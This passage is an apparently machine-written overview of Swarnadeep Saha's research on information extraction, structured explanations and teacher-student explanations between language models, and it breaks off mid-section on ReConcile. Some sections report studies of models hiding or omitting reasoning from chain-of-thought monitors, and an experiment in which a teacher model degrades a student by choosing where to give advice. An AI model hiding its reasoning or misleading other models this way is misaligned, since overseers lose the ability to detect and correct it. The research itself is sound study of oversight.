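# Swarnadeep Saha: career and research from UNC Chapel Hill to Meta FAIR

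## Education, employers and early work on extracting facts from text

Swarnadeep Saha is a machine-learning researcher who studies how language models reason, explain their answers and judge other models' answers. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Saha earned a PhD at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill under Mohit Bansal, and in August 2024 joined Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), a research lab at Meta, to work with Jason Weston.

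Saha's work bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, in two ways. Developers often use one model's scores to train another, so a flaw in the scoring model becomes a flaw in what the second model learns. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps a human overseer only if someone can check the steps and the steps are related to how the model reached its answer. Most of Saha's papers are framed as work on reasoning and evaluation, not safety, and nearly all have multiple authors.

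### From Kolkata to Chapel Hill

Saha studied computer science at Jadavpur University in Kolkata from 2010 to 2014, then worked for a year as a software developer on Adobe's Acrobat Reader team in Noida. Saha began doing research during a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, from 2015 to 2017, under the computer scientist Mausam. The thesis, *Open Information Extraction from Numerical and Conjunctive Sentences*, won IIT Delhi's award for the best master's thesis in computer science. Saha was a research engineer at IBM Research in Bangalore from July 2017 to June 2019 and began a PhD later in 2019. These dates and the award come from a CV Saha wrote in early 2024.

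Two fellowships supported Saha's doctorate. One was UNC's Munroe and Rebecca Cobey Fellowship, which Saha acknowledged in a paper as early as 2020. The other, the Google PhD Fellowship in natural language processing, provided full funding for 2023 and 2024 and, according to Saha, went to eight students worldwide. Saha also did three internships during the doctorate, two of them at the lab Saha later joined.

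| Period | Employer | Mentors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2021 | Salesforce AI Research, Palo Alto | Nazneen Rajani, Jesse Vig | Whether examples that are hard for a model are also hard to explain |
| May–December 2022 | FAIR, Seattle | Asli Celikyilmaz | Multi-step reasoning for turning tables and similar data into text |
| May–December 2023 | FAIR, Palo Alto | Xian Li, Jason Weston | Evaluating language models |

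The 2023 internship produced Branch-Solve-Merge, an early paper on language models as judges, and began the collaboration with Weston.

Peter Hase, another frequent collaborator, co-authored the paper from Saha's Salesforce internship but was not an internship mentor. Saha's publication list, *Research*, shows four papers with Hase between 2022 and 2024, and Bansal co-authored all four. Saha defended the doctoral thesis, *Multi-step Reasoning over Natural Language*, in April 2024.

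### Facts with numbers in them

Saha's master's thesis dealt with open information extraction, which turns sentences into short relation statements (subject; relation; object). For example, an extractor should turn "Gates remained as chairman" into (Gates; remained as; chairman). An open extractor takes the wording of the relation from the sentence itself, so it can run over text on any subject, whereas a closed extractor looks only for relations listed beforehand, such as a country's population.

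Open IE systems have difficulty extracting numerical facts in a useful form. Given "Microsoft has 100,000 employees", Open IE 4.2, a leading extractor of the time, returned (Microsoft; has; 100,000 employees). This is true, but the relation "has" is of little use to a program looking for the size of Microsoft's workforce. In *Bootstrapping for Numerical Open IE* (2017), Saha, Pal and Mausam aimed to extract (Microsoft; has number of employees; 100,000) instead. Other sentences don't name the relation. In "James Valley is nearly 600 miles long", the adjective "long" implies length, and in a sentence about 5 square kilometres of orchards, only the unit indicates area.

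Their system, BONIE, learns by bootstrapping. It starts from reliable facts, finds other sentences that express the same facts, and learns new phrasings from them. The team first wrote a handful of patterns by hand, each a small piece of a sentence's grammatical tree. One of them matches "India has a population of 1.2 billion" and yields the seed fact (India; population; 1.2 billion). The patterns extracted some 21,000 seed facts from about 20 million web sentences containing numbers. BONIE then searched 7 million sentences for the same subject, relation word and quantity, which produced about 18,500 pairs of a sentence and a fact. It learned around 7,000 new patterns from these pairs, and the team kept the 1,000 most frequent. A pattern learned from a sentence about India's population can then extract the customer base of Microsoft Windows from a sentence with the same grammatical structure.

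Matching requires care because two texts rarely give a figure identically. BONIE requires the units to agree and allows the quantities to differ by a small margin, 2% in the final version. The paper's example pairs 1.2 billion with 1.25 billion, a gap of about 4%, which that setting would reject. Results changed little for margins between 2% and 5%. Vague seeds are a more serious problem. A fact such as (Michael; drove; 20; kms) can match a sentence about a different Michael and a different drive, so the team kept only seeds that also appeared in Yago, an existing database of facts.

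Two annotators judged each extraction from 2,000 test sentences, and the results show how much depends on this cleaning. Precision is the share of extractions that are correct.

| System | Precision (%) | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Open IE 4.2 | 62.50 | 296 |
| BONIE, hand-written patterns only | 85.71 | 72 |
| BONIE, with learned patterns and no filtering | 13.88 | 362 |
| BONIE, complete | 77.23 | 458 |

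Without filters, about six in seven of BONIE's extractions were wrong. With the filters and a last step that rewrites "long" as "length" or adds "number of", BONIE found 50% more correct facts than Open IE 4.2, and a larger share of its extractions were correct. Some of this advantage comes from attempting a task that Open IE 4.2 did not, since Open IE 4.2 treated a number like any other word.

One author marked every numerical fact in 100 sentences, and BONIE had found only about 48% of them. Conjunctions accounted for two-thirds of the misses. For instance, BONIE failed to extract women's retirement age from "The retirement age for men is 65 years and 68 years for women".

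### Sentences with "and" in them

The second paper, *Open Information Extraction from Conjunctive Sentences* (Saha and Mausam, 2018), addressed that gap by breaking a sentence into simple ones before extraction. For example, "Gates transferred his duties to Ray Ozzie and Craig Mundie" becomes two sentences with one recipient each, and an ordinary extractor handles both.

It is hard to tell where the joined pieces, called conjuncts, begin and end. In "Angels danced in the air and settled reverently into their alcoves," for example, the grammatical parser that Saha and Mausam used attached "Angels" to the first conjunct only, which leaves the second simple sentence without a subject. In a sample of 100 sentences, the parser got 32 right, and in 57 of the 68 failures the first and last conjuncts were too long. Their program, CALM, therefore tries successively shorter versions: "danced in the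 air", "in the air", "the air", "air". For each version, it builds the simple sentences and scores how natural they sound.

The score comes from a language model of an older kind, a table of how often short runs of words occur in a large body of text and not a neural network. Scoring the whole sentence works badly. If CALM wrongly takes "the air" as the first conjunct, the second simple sentence reads "Angels danced in settled reverently into their alcoves", and most of that is perfectly good English copied from the original. Only the seam is bad. So CALM multiplies just the probabilities of the words after the seam, each given the three words before it, and takes a root to allow for length:

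$$
\Big[P(\text{settled}\mid\text{Angels danced in})\times P(\text{reverently}\mid\text{danced in settled})\times P(\text{into}\mid\text{in settled reverently})\Big]^{1/3}
$$

CALM uses grammatical rules to catch errors that remain after scoring. For example, every simple sentence needs a subject, and no split may divide a name, which rules out "Donald flew back to U.S." from a sentence about Donald Trump. When a sentence has several conjunctions, CALM arranges the lists of conjuncts in a tree, because one list may sit entirely inside a piece of another but may not partly overlap it. It then corrects the lists, starting with the smallest.

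Some sentences should not be split because splitting changes their meaning. "The average of 3 and 5 is 4" would become "The average of 3 is 4", which is false. "Adam's nationality is French or German" would yield two claims, neither of which follows from the original. Saha and Mausam therefore did not split sentences at "or" or "nor", and they listed words that block a split, among them "between", "total", "sum" and "average". They acknowledged that the list was incomplete. For example, an 18% rise in Japan's combined sales of cars, trucks and buses does not mean that car sales rose by 18%, but the sentence describing that rise contains none of the listed words.

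On 100 web sentences with conjunctions, Open IE 4.2 extracted 199 correct facts alone and 349 after CALM had split the sentences, while precision rose from 70.04% to 74.80%. On news and Wikipedia text, the number of correct facts rose from 172 to 315. Saha and Mausam attributed most of the increase to conjunctions inside subjects and objects, where splitting adds little information. An extractor that returns one fact with "Ray Ozzie and Craig Mundie" as its object loses little compared with one that returns two facts. The improvement in finding the boundaries of conjuncts was much smaller. On 577 news sentences, a combined measure of precision and recall for the simple sentences rose from 89.17 to 91.00. CALM yielded about as many correct facts as the best existing boundary finder on sentences with two conjuncts (330 against 323) and clearly more on longer lists (445 against 346), which the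 other system could not fully separate. The method went into Open IE 5.0, the next public release.

Both papers are part of Saha's IIT Delhi thesis. The first appeared at a conference that opened at the end of July 2017, the month he started at IBM. The second lists IBM as his affiliation, with a footnote explaining that most of the work was done at IIT Delhi.

### Grading student answers at IBM

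At IBM, Saha worked instead on automatically grading short student answers for Watson Tutor, a conversational tutoring system that IBM developed with the education company Pearson. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a student's answer of a sentence or two, and must decide whether the student's answer is correct.

Saha, Foltz and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Multi-Domain Learning for Automatic Short Answer Grading*, started from the observation that some ways of matching a student's answer to a reference answer apply in every subject, while others are specific to one. Asked what happens to the pitch when a string is pulled tighter, a student may write that the pitch would be higher if she pulled it tight, where the reference answer begins with "when the string is tighter". Swapping the clauses this way does not change the meaning in any subject. But to grade a question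 about electric circuits, a grader also needs to know that a motor that "works" is one that "runs", and the two words are not equivalent in every subject.

Their network therefore contains one general scorer and a separate scorer for each school subject. Each scorer turns the reference answer and the student answer into lists of numbers, compares them, and outputs a score for each possible grade. For an answer $x$ from subject $d$, the network adds the two sets of scores and converts the sum into probabilities:

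$$
P(x)=\sigma\big(S_d(x)+S_g(x)\big)
$$

Here $S_d$ is the subject's scorer, $S_g$ is the general scorer, and $\sigma$ is the function that makes the results add up to one. Training cycles through the subjects. The general scorer learns from every batch of answers and each subject scorer learns only from its own subject's batches, so small collections from many subjects can make up for the lack of a single large one. Saha and colleagues reported that combining the scorers gave better results than earlier systems on a public benchmark, and better results than either kind of scorer alone on both that benchmark and a private industry dataset.

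Saha received a lab-wide research award and a manager's award twice for this work. Years later, Saha took up another form of the task and began training language models to grade other language models' answers, often without a reference answer.

### The "and" problem again, in the PhD

In the first year or so at UNC, Saha returned to conjunctions, this time asking whether the new neural language models understood what "and" and "or" mean. The 2018 program had only needed to split sentences correctly.

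Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020), in *ConjNLI*, tested this with natural language inference, a standard task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They took sentences from Wikipedia and removed, added or replaced one conjunct to make the second sentence of each pair. Two experts labelled the pairs, and the 1,623 on which they agreed became the dataset. Often the inference is simple. For example, someone who is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party is a member of the Democratic Party. But on the literal reading the team adopted, an album that lasts "9 minutes and 9 seconds" does not last 9 minutes. BERT, a widely used model at the time, answered that it does.

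RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 65.5% on the test pairs, against about 87.5% on the general inference dataset it was trained on. Always answering "leaves it open" would score 46.7%. In a further experiment, the team changed "and" to "either-or" in 100 pairs and corrected the labels, but none of RoBERTa's answers changed. This suggests that it scored lower on the test pairs because it had learned to treat a sentence made of words from another sentence as following from it, regardless of the conjunction.

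To fix this, the team tried fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. They generated 15,000 examples and labeled them automatically using rules based on warning words, like those from 2018. For example, "total" signals that the conjuncts belong together. The rules correctly labeled 70% of a sample of 100. Fine-tuning on these examples alone raised the ConjNLI score to 66.4% but lowered the score on the general dataset from about 87.5% to 76.6%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, redrawn each round, kept the general score at about 87% and raised the ConjNLI score to 67.9%.

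That is a gain of 2.4 points, and in most of the corrected examples "and" behaves as it does in formal logic. The scores come from 2020 models and are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The either-or experiment is still relevant because a model got most of the "and" pairs right for a reason unrelated to the meaning of "and", which its right answers alone could not reveal. In the same year Saha and other colleagues published PRover, which has a model produce a proof along with its answer.

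### At FAIR

Saha joined FAIR's Core ML team in August 2024 and later moved to the Alignment team, where the work concerns reward models, whose scores are used to train other models. Saha also describes the research as being about "self-improving" and "co-improving" language models. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) use "co-improving" for building AI systems that do AI research with people. They consider this safer and easier to achieve than building systems that improve themselves alone.

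Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced her departure in spring 2025. Some insiders then told Goldman (2025) that the lab was in decline (*Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*), while Meta spoke of "a new beginning". In October, Meta announced about 600 job cuts in its AI unit, including at FAIR, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun's Exit Deals a Blow to Meta's AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*. News broke in November that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving. This followed a restructuring that SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025) connects with a change in his reporting line.

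Weston was still at the company that December, when Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) listed a talk by Weston on self-improvement in language models. The most recent confirmation that Saha was on the Alignment team and working with Weston is from May 2026.

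## Explanations as proofs and graphs

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, as RoBERTa did on many of the "and" pairs in ConjNLI. From 2020 to 2022, Saha, Bansal and their co-authors trained models to give a reason with each answer, in a form that a person or a program could check. They called these structured explanations, meaning proofs, graphs or trees built from separate steps.

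Language models more often give explanations in free text than as graphs. Free text can express anything, but a program cannot easily detect a skipped step or a circular argument in it. In a graph, a skipped step can leave a gap and a circular argument makes a loop, and a short program can find both.

An explanation that passes such checks may still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. If a student copies a neighbour's answer and then works out a valid proof of it, the proof is not how the student got the answer.

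### Proofs from facts and rules

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) builds on a task that Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson introduced the same year. A model reads a set of facts and rules in plain English, then a statement, and decides whether the statement is true. Clark's team had already trained RoBERTa to do this with high accuracy, but their system returned only "true" or "false". PRover also returns a proof, which is a graph of the relevant facts and rules. An arrow runs from each fact to the rule that uses it, and from one rule to another when the second uses the first one's conclusion.

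Suppose the facts are "Robin is a bird" and "Robin is healthy", the rule is "If something is a bird and healthy, it can fly", and the statement to judge is "Robin can fly". RoBERTa turns all four sentences into lists of numbers, which three small classifiers use. The first labels the statement true. The second selects the facts and rules that belong in the proof, in this case all three. The third estimates the probability, for each ordered pair of sentences, that an arrow runs from one to the other. Training adds the errors of the three classifiers, so they all shape the underlying network.

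Six arrows are possible among three sentences, but four of them make no sense in a proof: the two between the facts, and the two from the rule back to a fact. PRover leaves these out of training and has to learn only the arrows from each fact to the rule. When it answers a new question, it keeps the sentences that the second classifier chose and looks for the best valid set of arrows. If $\phi_{mn}$ is the estimated probability of an arrow from $m$ to $n$, and $e_{mn}$ is 1 when the proof includes that arrow and 0 when it does not, PRover maximises

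$$
\sum_{m\neq n}\Big[\phi_{mn}\,e_{mn}+(1-\phi_{mn})(1-e_{mn})\Big]
$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for the arrow from "Robin is a bird" and 0.4 for the arrow from "Robin is healthy". Keeping the first and dropping the second gives the highest score, 0.9 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.5, but leaves "Robin is healthy" unconnected to the rest of the proof. PRover requires a proof to be connected, so it keeps both arrows, for a score of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

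The datasets also count a statement as false if the rules cannot prove it. If the rule were that a bird can fly when it is not injured, and nothing showed that Robin was injured, the proof would include a special node for the missing evidence.

Requiring proofs to be connected made little difference, since only 57 proofs were disconnected without that requirement on a test set of about 20,000 questions. The restrictions on arrows during training mattered more. When the team removed every constraint, the share of exactly correct proofs fell from 87.1% to 81.9%, and restoring the constraints only when the model answered questions raised it to just 82.9%.

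Proofs became much harder to get right as they grew deeper. Depth is roughly the number of rules the model must apply one after another.

| Depth | Correct answers (%) | Exactly correct proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.2 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| All | 99.3 | 87.1 |

The measure is strict because one wrong arrow fails the whole proof. At depth 5, PRover got six of every seven arrows right on average. Learning to write proofs also seems to have improved its answers. On hand-written questions about birds and electric circuits, which neither system had trained on, PRover answered 86.5% correctly, compared with 80.1% for the earlier system.

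About 13% of questions in the main dataset have several proofs, as do 23% of those at depth 5. PRover could return only one. In one case it looked up a fact that gave the answer outright, although two longer proofs also existed. A reader can learn little from a lookup about whether the model can reason. In *multiPRover*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) therefore trained a model to find all the proofs. Asking PRover for its three best proofs did not work, because about two-thirds of those it returned were wrong.

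The better of the two multiPRover designs generates proofs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, and stops when it generates an empty proof. Because proofs have no natural order, training matches predicted proofs to true ones so as to minimize the total error. This raised the share of questions with the answer and every proof exactly right from 81.2% to 85.5%. At depth 5, the share was only 63.7%.

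### Arguments that rest on common sense

PRover's questions include every fact and rule that a proof needs, but people leave most of them out when they argue. In *ExplaGraphs*, Saha, Yadav and colleagues (2021) gave models a belief and an argument and asked for the stance (whether the argument supports or counters the belief) and a graph showing why.

In one example, the belief is "Since fast foods are greasy and fattening, banning them would control obesity", and the entire counterargument is "McDonalds has salads". The reader has to supply the missing step, that salads and fast food are both part of McDonald's, so McDonald's is not just greasy and fattening. The graph spells out this step by linking short phrases, and each link is labeled with a relation from a fixed list, such as "part of", "causes" or "desires".

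Software can enforce the rules about a graph's shape. The graph must be connected, contain no loops, have three to eight links, and include at least two phrases from the belief and two from the argument. A person has to check the rules about meaning. For example, if the belief is "Factory farming should be banned", the link (Factory farming; desires; banned) repeats the belief without explaining it. A correct graph must also lead from the argument to the belief and indicate only one stance.

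Crowdworkers wrote the beliefs, arguments and graphs. In some rounds they had to write arguments whose stance a model predicted incorrectly, which pushed them towards examples that need more background knowledge. Three workers checked each graph by trying to infer the stance from the belief and the graph, without seeing the argument. The graph passed if most of them got it right. At first 67% of the graphs passed. Other workers repaired those that failed, and after two rounds 90% passed. The finished dataset has 3,166 examples.

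The team tested two versions of T5, a general text-generating model. One predicted the stance and then wrote a graph to justify it, while the other wrote the graph first and used it to predict the stance. They also built a graph-first system that enforced the rules about the graph's shape, as PRover does. Each column below counts only examples that passed the previous column.

| System | Correct stance (%) | Well-formed graph (%) | Correct graph, human check (%) |
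|---|---|---|---|
| T5, stance first | 87.2 | 38.7 | 10.5 |
| T5, graph first | 69.0 | 32.5 | 8.7 |
| PRover-style system, graph first | 72.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Graphs written by people | 91.0 | 91.0 | 80.3 |

Enforcing rules about the graphs' shape produced far more well-formed graphs than T5 did, but barely increased the number of correct ones. Most errors in the models' graphs were in their content, which rules about loops or gaps can't catch. The team trained a second model to judge content automatically, but its judgments matched human ones only 68% of the time.

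In *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2022) improved T5's graphs with contrastive learning, which trains a model on wrong examples as well as right ones. The most useful wrong examples were graphs that crowdworkers had written and others had later corrected, because their mistakes were subtler and more varied than those a program had inserted.

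### Which examples are hard to explain

*Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022), the paper from Saha's Salesforce internship, returned to explanations closer to free text. It compared explanations written by people with those written by GPT-3, then a leading language model. The examples came from Winogrande, a set of sentences that each have a blank to fill using common sense. In one, Angela tries to calm Carrie at the airport because "_ was scared of flying", and the blank stands for Carrie.

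The team measured difficulty by training RoBERTa on the task and averaging the probability it gave the right answer during training. They collected human explanations for the 500 easiest and 500 hardest examples, plus 100 in between. Each explanation had to be an if-then rule about X and Y that did not name the two options, so that nobody could simply repeat the answer. For each test example, they gave GPT-3 the correct answer and five similar examples with human explanations. Three raters judged each explanation on its grammar, whether it supported the answer, and whether it would apply to other cases.

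GPT-3's grammar was as good as people's at every level of difficulty. On easy examples, its explanations also supported the answer about as well as people's did, although people's were more general. On hard examples, people won more of the head-to-head comparisons than GPT-3 did, by 40 percentage points on support and 38 on generality. In one hard example, Helen is curious how a ball broke a window, "because the _ was hard". The answer is "window", since a hard window should not break easily. GPT-3 wrote that a hard thing tends to break a softer thing it hits, which would support "ball" instead.

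People also struggled, writing acceptably general rules for only about two-thirds of the hard examples. GPT-3's explanations read equally well whether they were good or bad, so readers could not use fluency to spot the bad ones on the examples where an explanation would be most useful. Saha and colleagues acknowledged that the study did not test faithfulness. The team gave GPT-3 the answer to explain, and the raters judged only whether the explanation was acceptable.

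### Summaries that run as programs

*Summarization Programs* (Saha, Zhang et al., 2022), which Hase also co-authored, applied tree-shaped explanations to summaries of news articles. Each summary sentence has its own tree. The leaves are sentences from the article, and three operations turn them into the summary sentence: compression shortens a sentence, paraphrase rewords it, and fusion merges two into one. A separate neural network carries out each operation.

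Nobody had written such trees for existing summaries, so the team built a search procedure to find them. It starts from the article's sentences, tries the operations, and keeps results whose wording is closer to a human-written summary. The team then trained a model on these trees. Given a new article, the model writes a tree as a line of code, and the three networks run it to produce the summary.

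In a small study, people tried to write the trees behind the model's summaries. After they saw examples of the model's own trees, running the trees they wrote for new articles produced summaries closer to the model's. The explanations therefore helped people predict what the model would do, which is a stronger test than asking whether they like an explanation. However, models that wrote summaries directly still scored better on ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

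### Whether the proof produced the answer

The main objection to this line of work is that a model can give a valid proof with its answer without having used that proof to reach the answer. This applies to PRover, which uses separate classifiers on top of the same network to produce the answer and the proof. At depth 5, PRover got 99.3% of answers right but only 65.1% of proofs, so on about a third of the questions it gave the right answer with a wrong proof.

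Saha and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that a later design could predict the answer from the proof. They defended PRover by noting that when its proof was right, its answer almost always was too. This is weak evidence on the main test set, where 99% of answers were right, because the same would hold even if answers and proofs were unrelated. The questions about birds and circuits are more informative, because PRover got only 86.5% of answers and 80.7% of proofs right. If the two were unrelated, both would be right on about 70% of these questions, but both were right on 80.5%. Right answers and right proofs therefore tend to occur together, but they would also do so if some questions were easier for both classifiers.

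The graph-first models in ExplaGraphs avoid part of the problem, since the graph is an input to the stance prediction, but they were less accurate. T5's stance accuracy was 18 points lower when the prediction used its own poor graphs.

*Summarization Programs* contains the best reply, because there the tree generates the summary. Saha and colleagues wrote that their programs "exactly describe the reasoning process of the overall system", and contrasted this with chain of thought, where the final answer need not follow from the written steps. The claim holds for the sequence of operations, but why the model chose that sequence and what happens inside each of the three networks remain as obscure as in any other neural network.

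RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3 are now outdated, and so are their scores. The objection has become more important, because current models write long chains of thought that developers read for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices in building models could weaken it.

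A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of how it reached its answer if it can reason without writing, or can control what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines both abilities. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on model-generated text could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers called the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a small open model lost more than 90% of its control over its written reasoning during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

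The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published its findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). Taylor and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

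Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by instructing models to do it, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the report has no data on how often it happens in ordinary use. The result on unwritten reasoning matters even without such an instruction. A model that can work through a 40-minute problem silently can also write a valid proof afterwards, and someone who checked every step would learn that the answer was right but not how the model found it.

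## Explanations passed from one model to another

A model's explanation may help another reader find the answer even if it reveals little about how the model found it. In 2023, Saha began to test whether explanations help in this way, with Bansal, Peter Hase and others at UNC. The reader in these experiments was a second language model, so the team could measure how many more questions it got right when given explanations.

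### A teacher and a student

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, paired a teacher model with a student model, usually a smaller one. On its own, the student writes a chain of thought and then an answer. When the teacher intervenes, its explanation replaces the student's chain of thought, and the student writes only the answer. The explanation gives background facts or a first step without stating the answer. Because explaining uses resources, the teacher may intervene on only a fixed share of the questions, which the team varied from none to all.

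Most of the results come from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated steps (for example, "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?"). The team also used CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The models came from two families, Flan-T5 and LLaMA, and the largest had about 80 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the smallest.

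In the first experiment, the teacher model gave explanations for randomly chosen questions. The table shows accuracy on StrategyQA with no explanations and with an explanation for every question.

| Student | Teacher | Student alone (%) | Always explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL (larger) | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large | People | 58.5 | 82.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B (larger) | 61.1 | 69.4 |
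| LLaMA-7B | People | 61.1 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B (smaller) | 77.6 | 69.1 |

Explanations from larger models improved smaller models' accuracy, but those from smaller models reduced larger models' accuracy. The human explanations that came with the dataset helped far more than any model's, although their writers had no particular student in mind. Larger teachers also helped on the other datasets, raising Flan-T5-Large's accuracy from 84.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA and LLaMA-7B's from 9.6% to 12.3% on GSM8K, where the teacher gave only the first step of the solution.

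### Choosing when to step in

A teacher with a limited budget should spend it where an explanation will change a wrong answer into a right one. To find those questions, the teacher model first sees a few examples of the student's answers, some with help and some without. It then imitates the student on each new question, once with student-style reasoning and once with its own explanation. The expected gain from stepping in, which the paper calls expected utility, is

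$$
\hat U=\hat c_{\text{post}}-\hat c_{\text{pre}}
$$

where $\hat c_{\text{pre}}$ is the probability of the correct answer in the imitation without help, and $\hat c_{\text{post}}$ is the probability with it. These invented numbers illustrate the ranking:

| Question | Without help | With help | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

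A teacher that can explain only one question picks A. If it considered only the student's chances of answering correctly after an explanation, it would pick B, where the student hardly needs help. If it had to explain all three, its explanation of C would do harm.

With Flan-T5-XL teaching Flan-T5-Large, explaining the 20% of questions the teacher ranked highest raised the student's accuracy from 58.5% to 67.8%, compared with 60.4% for a random 20%. Accuracy peaked at 71.3% when the teacher explained 40%, then fell to 63.0% when it explained everything. The teacher's imitation of the student was still rough, since ranking questions by the student's real probabilities gave 76.6% when the teacher explained 20%, and 81.5% at best. Salhan, Caines and Buttery write in *Pedagogical Alignment of LLMs requires Diverse Cognitively-Inspired Proxies* that language models also struggle to find the errors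 in a student's reasoning.

These figures also depend on giving the teacher the correct answers, which it needs to compute the gain. When the team had the teacher use its own answers instead, the Flan-T5 pair's advantage over random choice almost disappeared (62.3% against 60.4%, at a budget of 20%). The advantage remained when LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B (66.2% against 62.3%), because the larger teacher's own answers were usually right.

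The answer key matters most for the paper's claim that weaker teachers can teach stronger students. Flan-T5-Large lowered Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 68.1% to 61.9% when it explained every question, but raised it to 72.6% when it could use the answer key to choose the best 60% of questions to explain. A weak model overseeing a stronger one would often be working on questions whose answers nobody knows.

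### Fitting the explanation to the student

The team next tried to tailor the explanations themselves to the student. They showed the teacher examples in which a human explanation had changed the student's answer from wrong to right, and asked it to write similar explanations. The results were shorter and more direct. When asked whether a computer can be programmed entirely in Boolean algebra, LLaMA-7B answered "no" after reading definitions of Boolean algebra and of a computer program. It correctly answered "yes" when the teacher instead wrote that Boolean algebra is used in programming.

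At a budget of 20%, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 69.0%, and Saha and colleagues reported that the improvement was not statistically significant. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from fitting the explanations to this particular student. The comparison was with a teacher that had seen randomly chosen human explanations, and the selected ones may be better for any reader. A fitted explanation could also be false and still lead the student to the right answer. One did so on a question about patient privacy by stating that Planned Parenthood, a healthcare provider, has no access to "your medical records".

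*Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) further supports the idea. In that study, explanations worked better as examples the more they resembled the student's own. Once adjusted to the student, a 7-billion-parameter teacher helped the much larger GPT-3.5 answer medical questions and outperformed human teachers by about 5%.

So far, the student had been given an explanation of each question it was answering. To test whether explanations also help on other questions, the team had LLaMA-65B explain two questions per round for five rounds, added these explained examples to LLaMA-7B's prompt, and tested the student on new questions without help. Accuracy rose from 55.7% after the first round to 61.6% after the fifth. With the same number of examples but no explanations, it ended at 57.9%, and with the student's own explanations, at 53.9%. The lead over unexplained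 examples varied by round and was only about one point after the third. The final 61.6% is close to LLaMA-7B's unaided score in the earlier experiments, where its prompt contained explanations written by people.

### A teacher that misleads

The last experiment reversed the teacher's aim in two ways. First, the teacher stepped in where the expected gain was lowest, on questions like C in the invented table. Flan-T5-Large's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 53.0% at a budget of 20%, and to 50.8% at 60%, about the accuracy expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

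The second way was to make the explanations false. The team edited human explanations to support the wrong answer, for example by stating that strawberries grow high up on a tree, and gave them to the teacher as examples to imitate. This lowered accuracy much less than the first way did. At most budgets, accuracy was one to three points below that of the honest teacher and still well above the student's accuracy alone.

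The student's performance therefore fell to chance because of which questions the teacher chose to explain. The teacher wrote its usual explanations, including its ordinary mistakes, and gave them where they would do harm. If a stronger model advised a weaker one this way, someone looking for planted falsehoods would find none. They could detect the pattern only by comparing the questions that got advice with those that didn't.

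The experiment is weaker evidence about whether an overseer would be fooled. The student had no chance to reject the advice, because the explanation replaced its own reasoning. An overseer could compare the explanation with its own reasoning, ask questions or consult another model. Saha and colleagues describe the danger as agents adopting explanations "with unwarranted trust in their correctness". The harmful teacher also needed the answer key, and researchers had set it up to do harm, so the result does not show how often a model would do this unprompted.

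### Models that discuss their answers

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had three models from different companies, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, discuss questions. Each model first answered separately, giving an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then read all the answers, explanations and confidences, and could keep or revise its own answer. The discussion ended when all three agreed or after three rounds. The prompts also included a few human explanations that had previously led one of the other models to correct its answer, chosen much as in the teacher-student study.

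The team's answer comes from a weighted vote. If model $i$ gives answer $a_i$ with confidence $p_i$, the winner is

$$
\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]
$$

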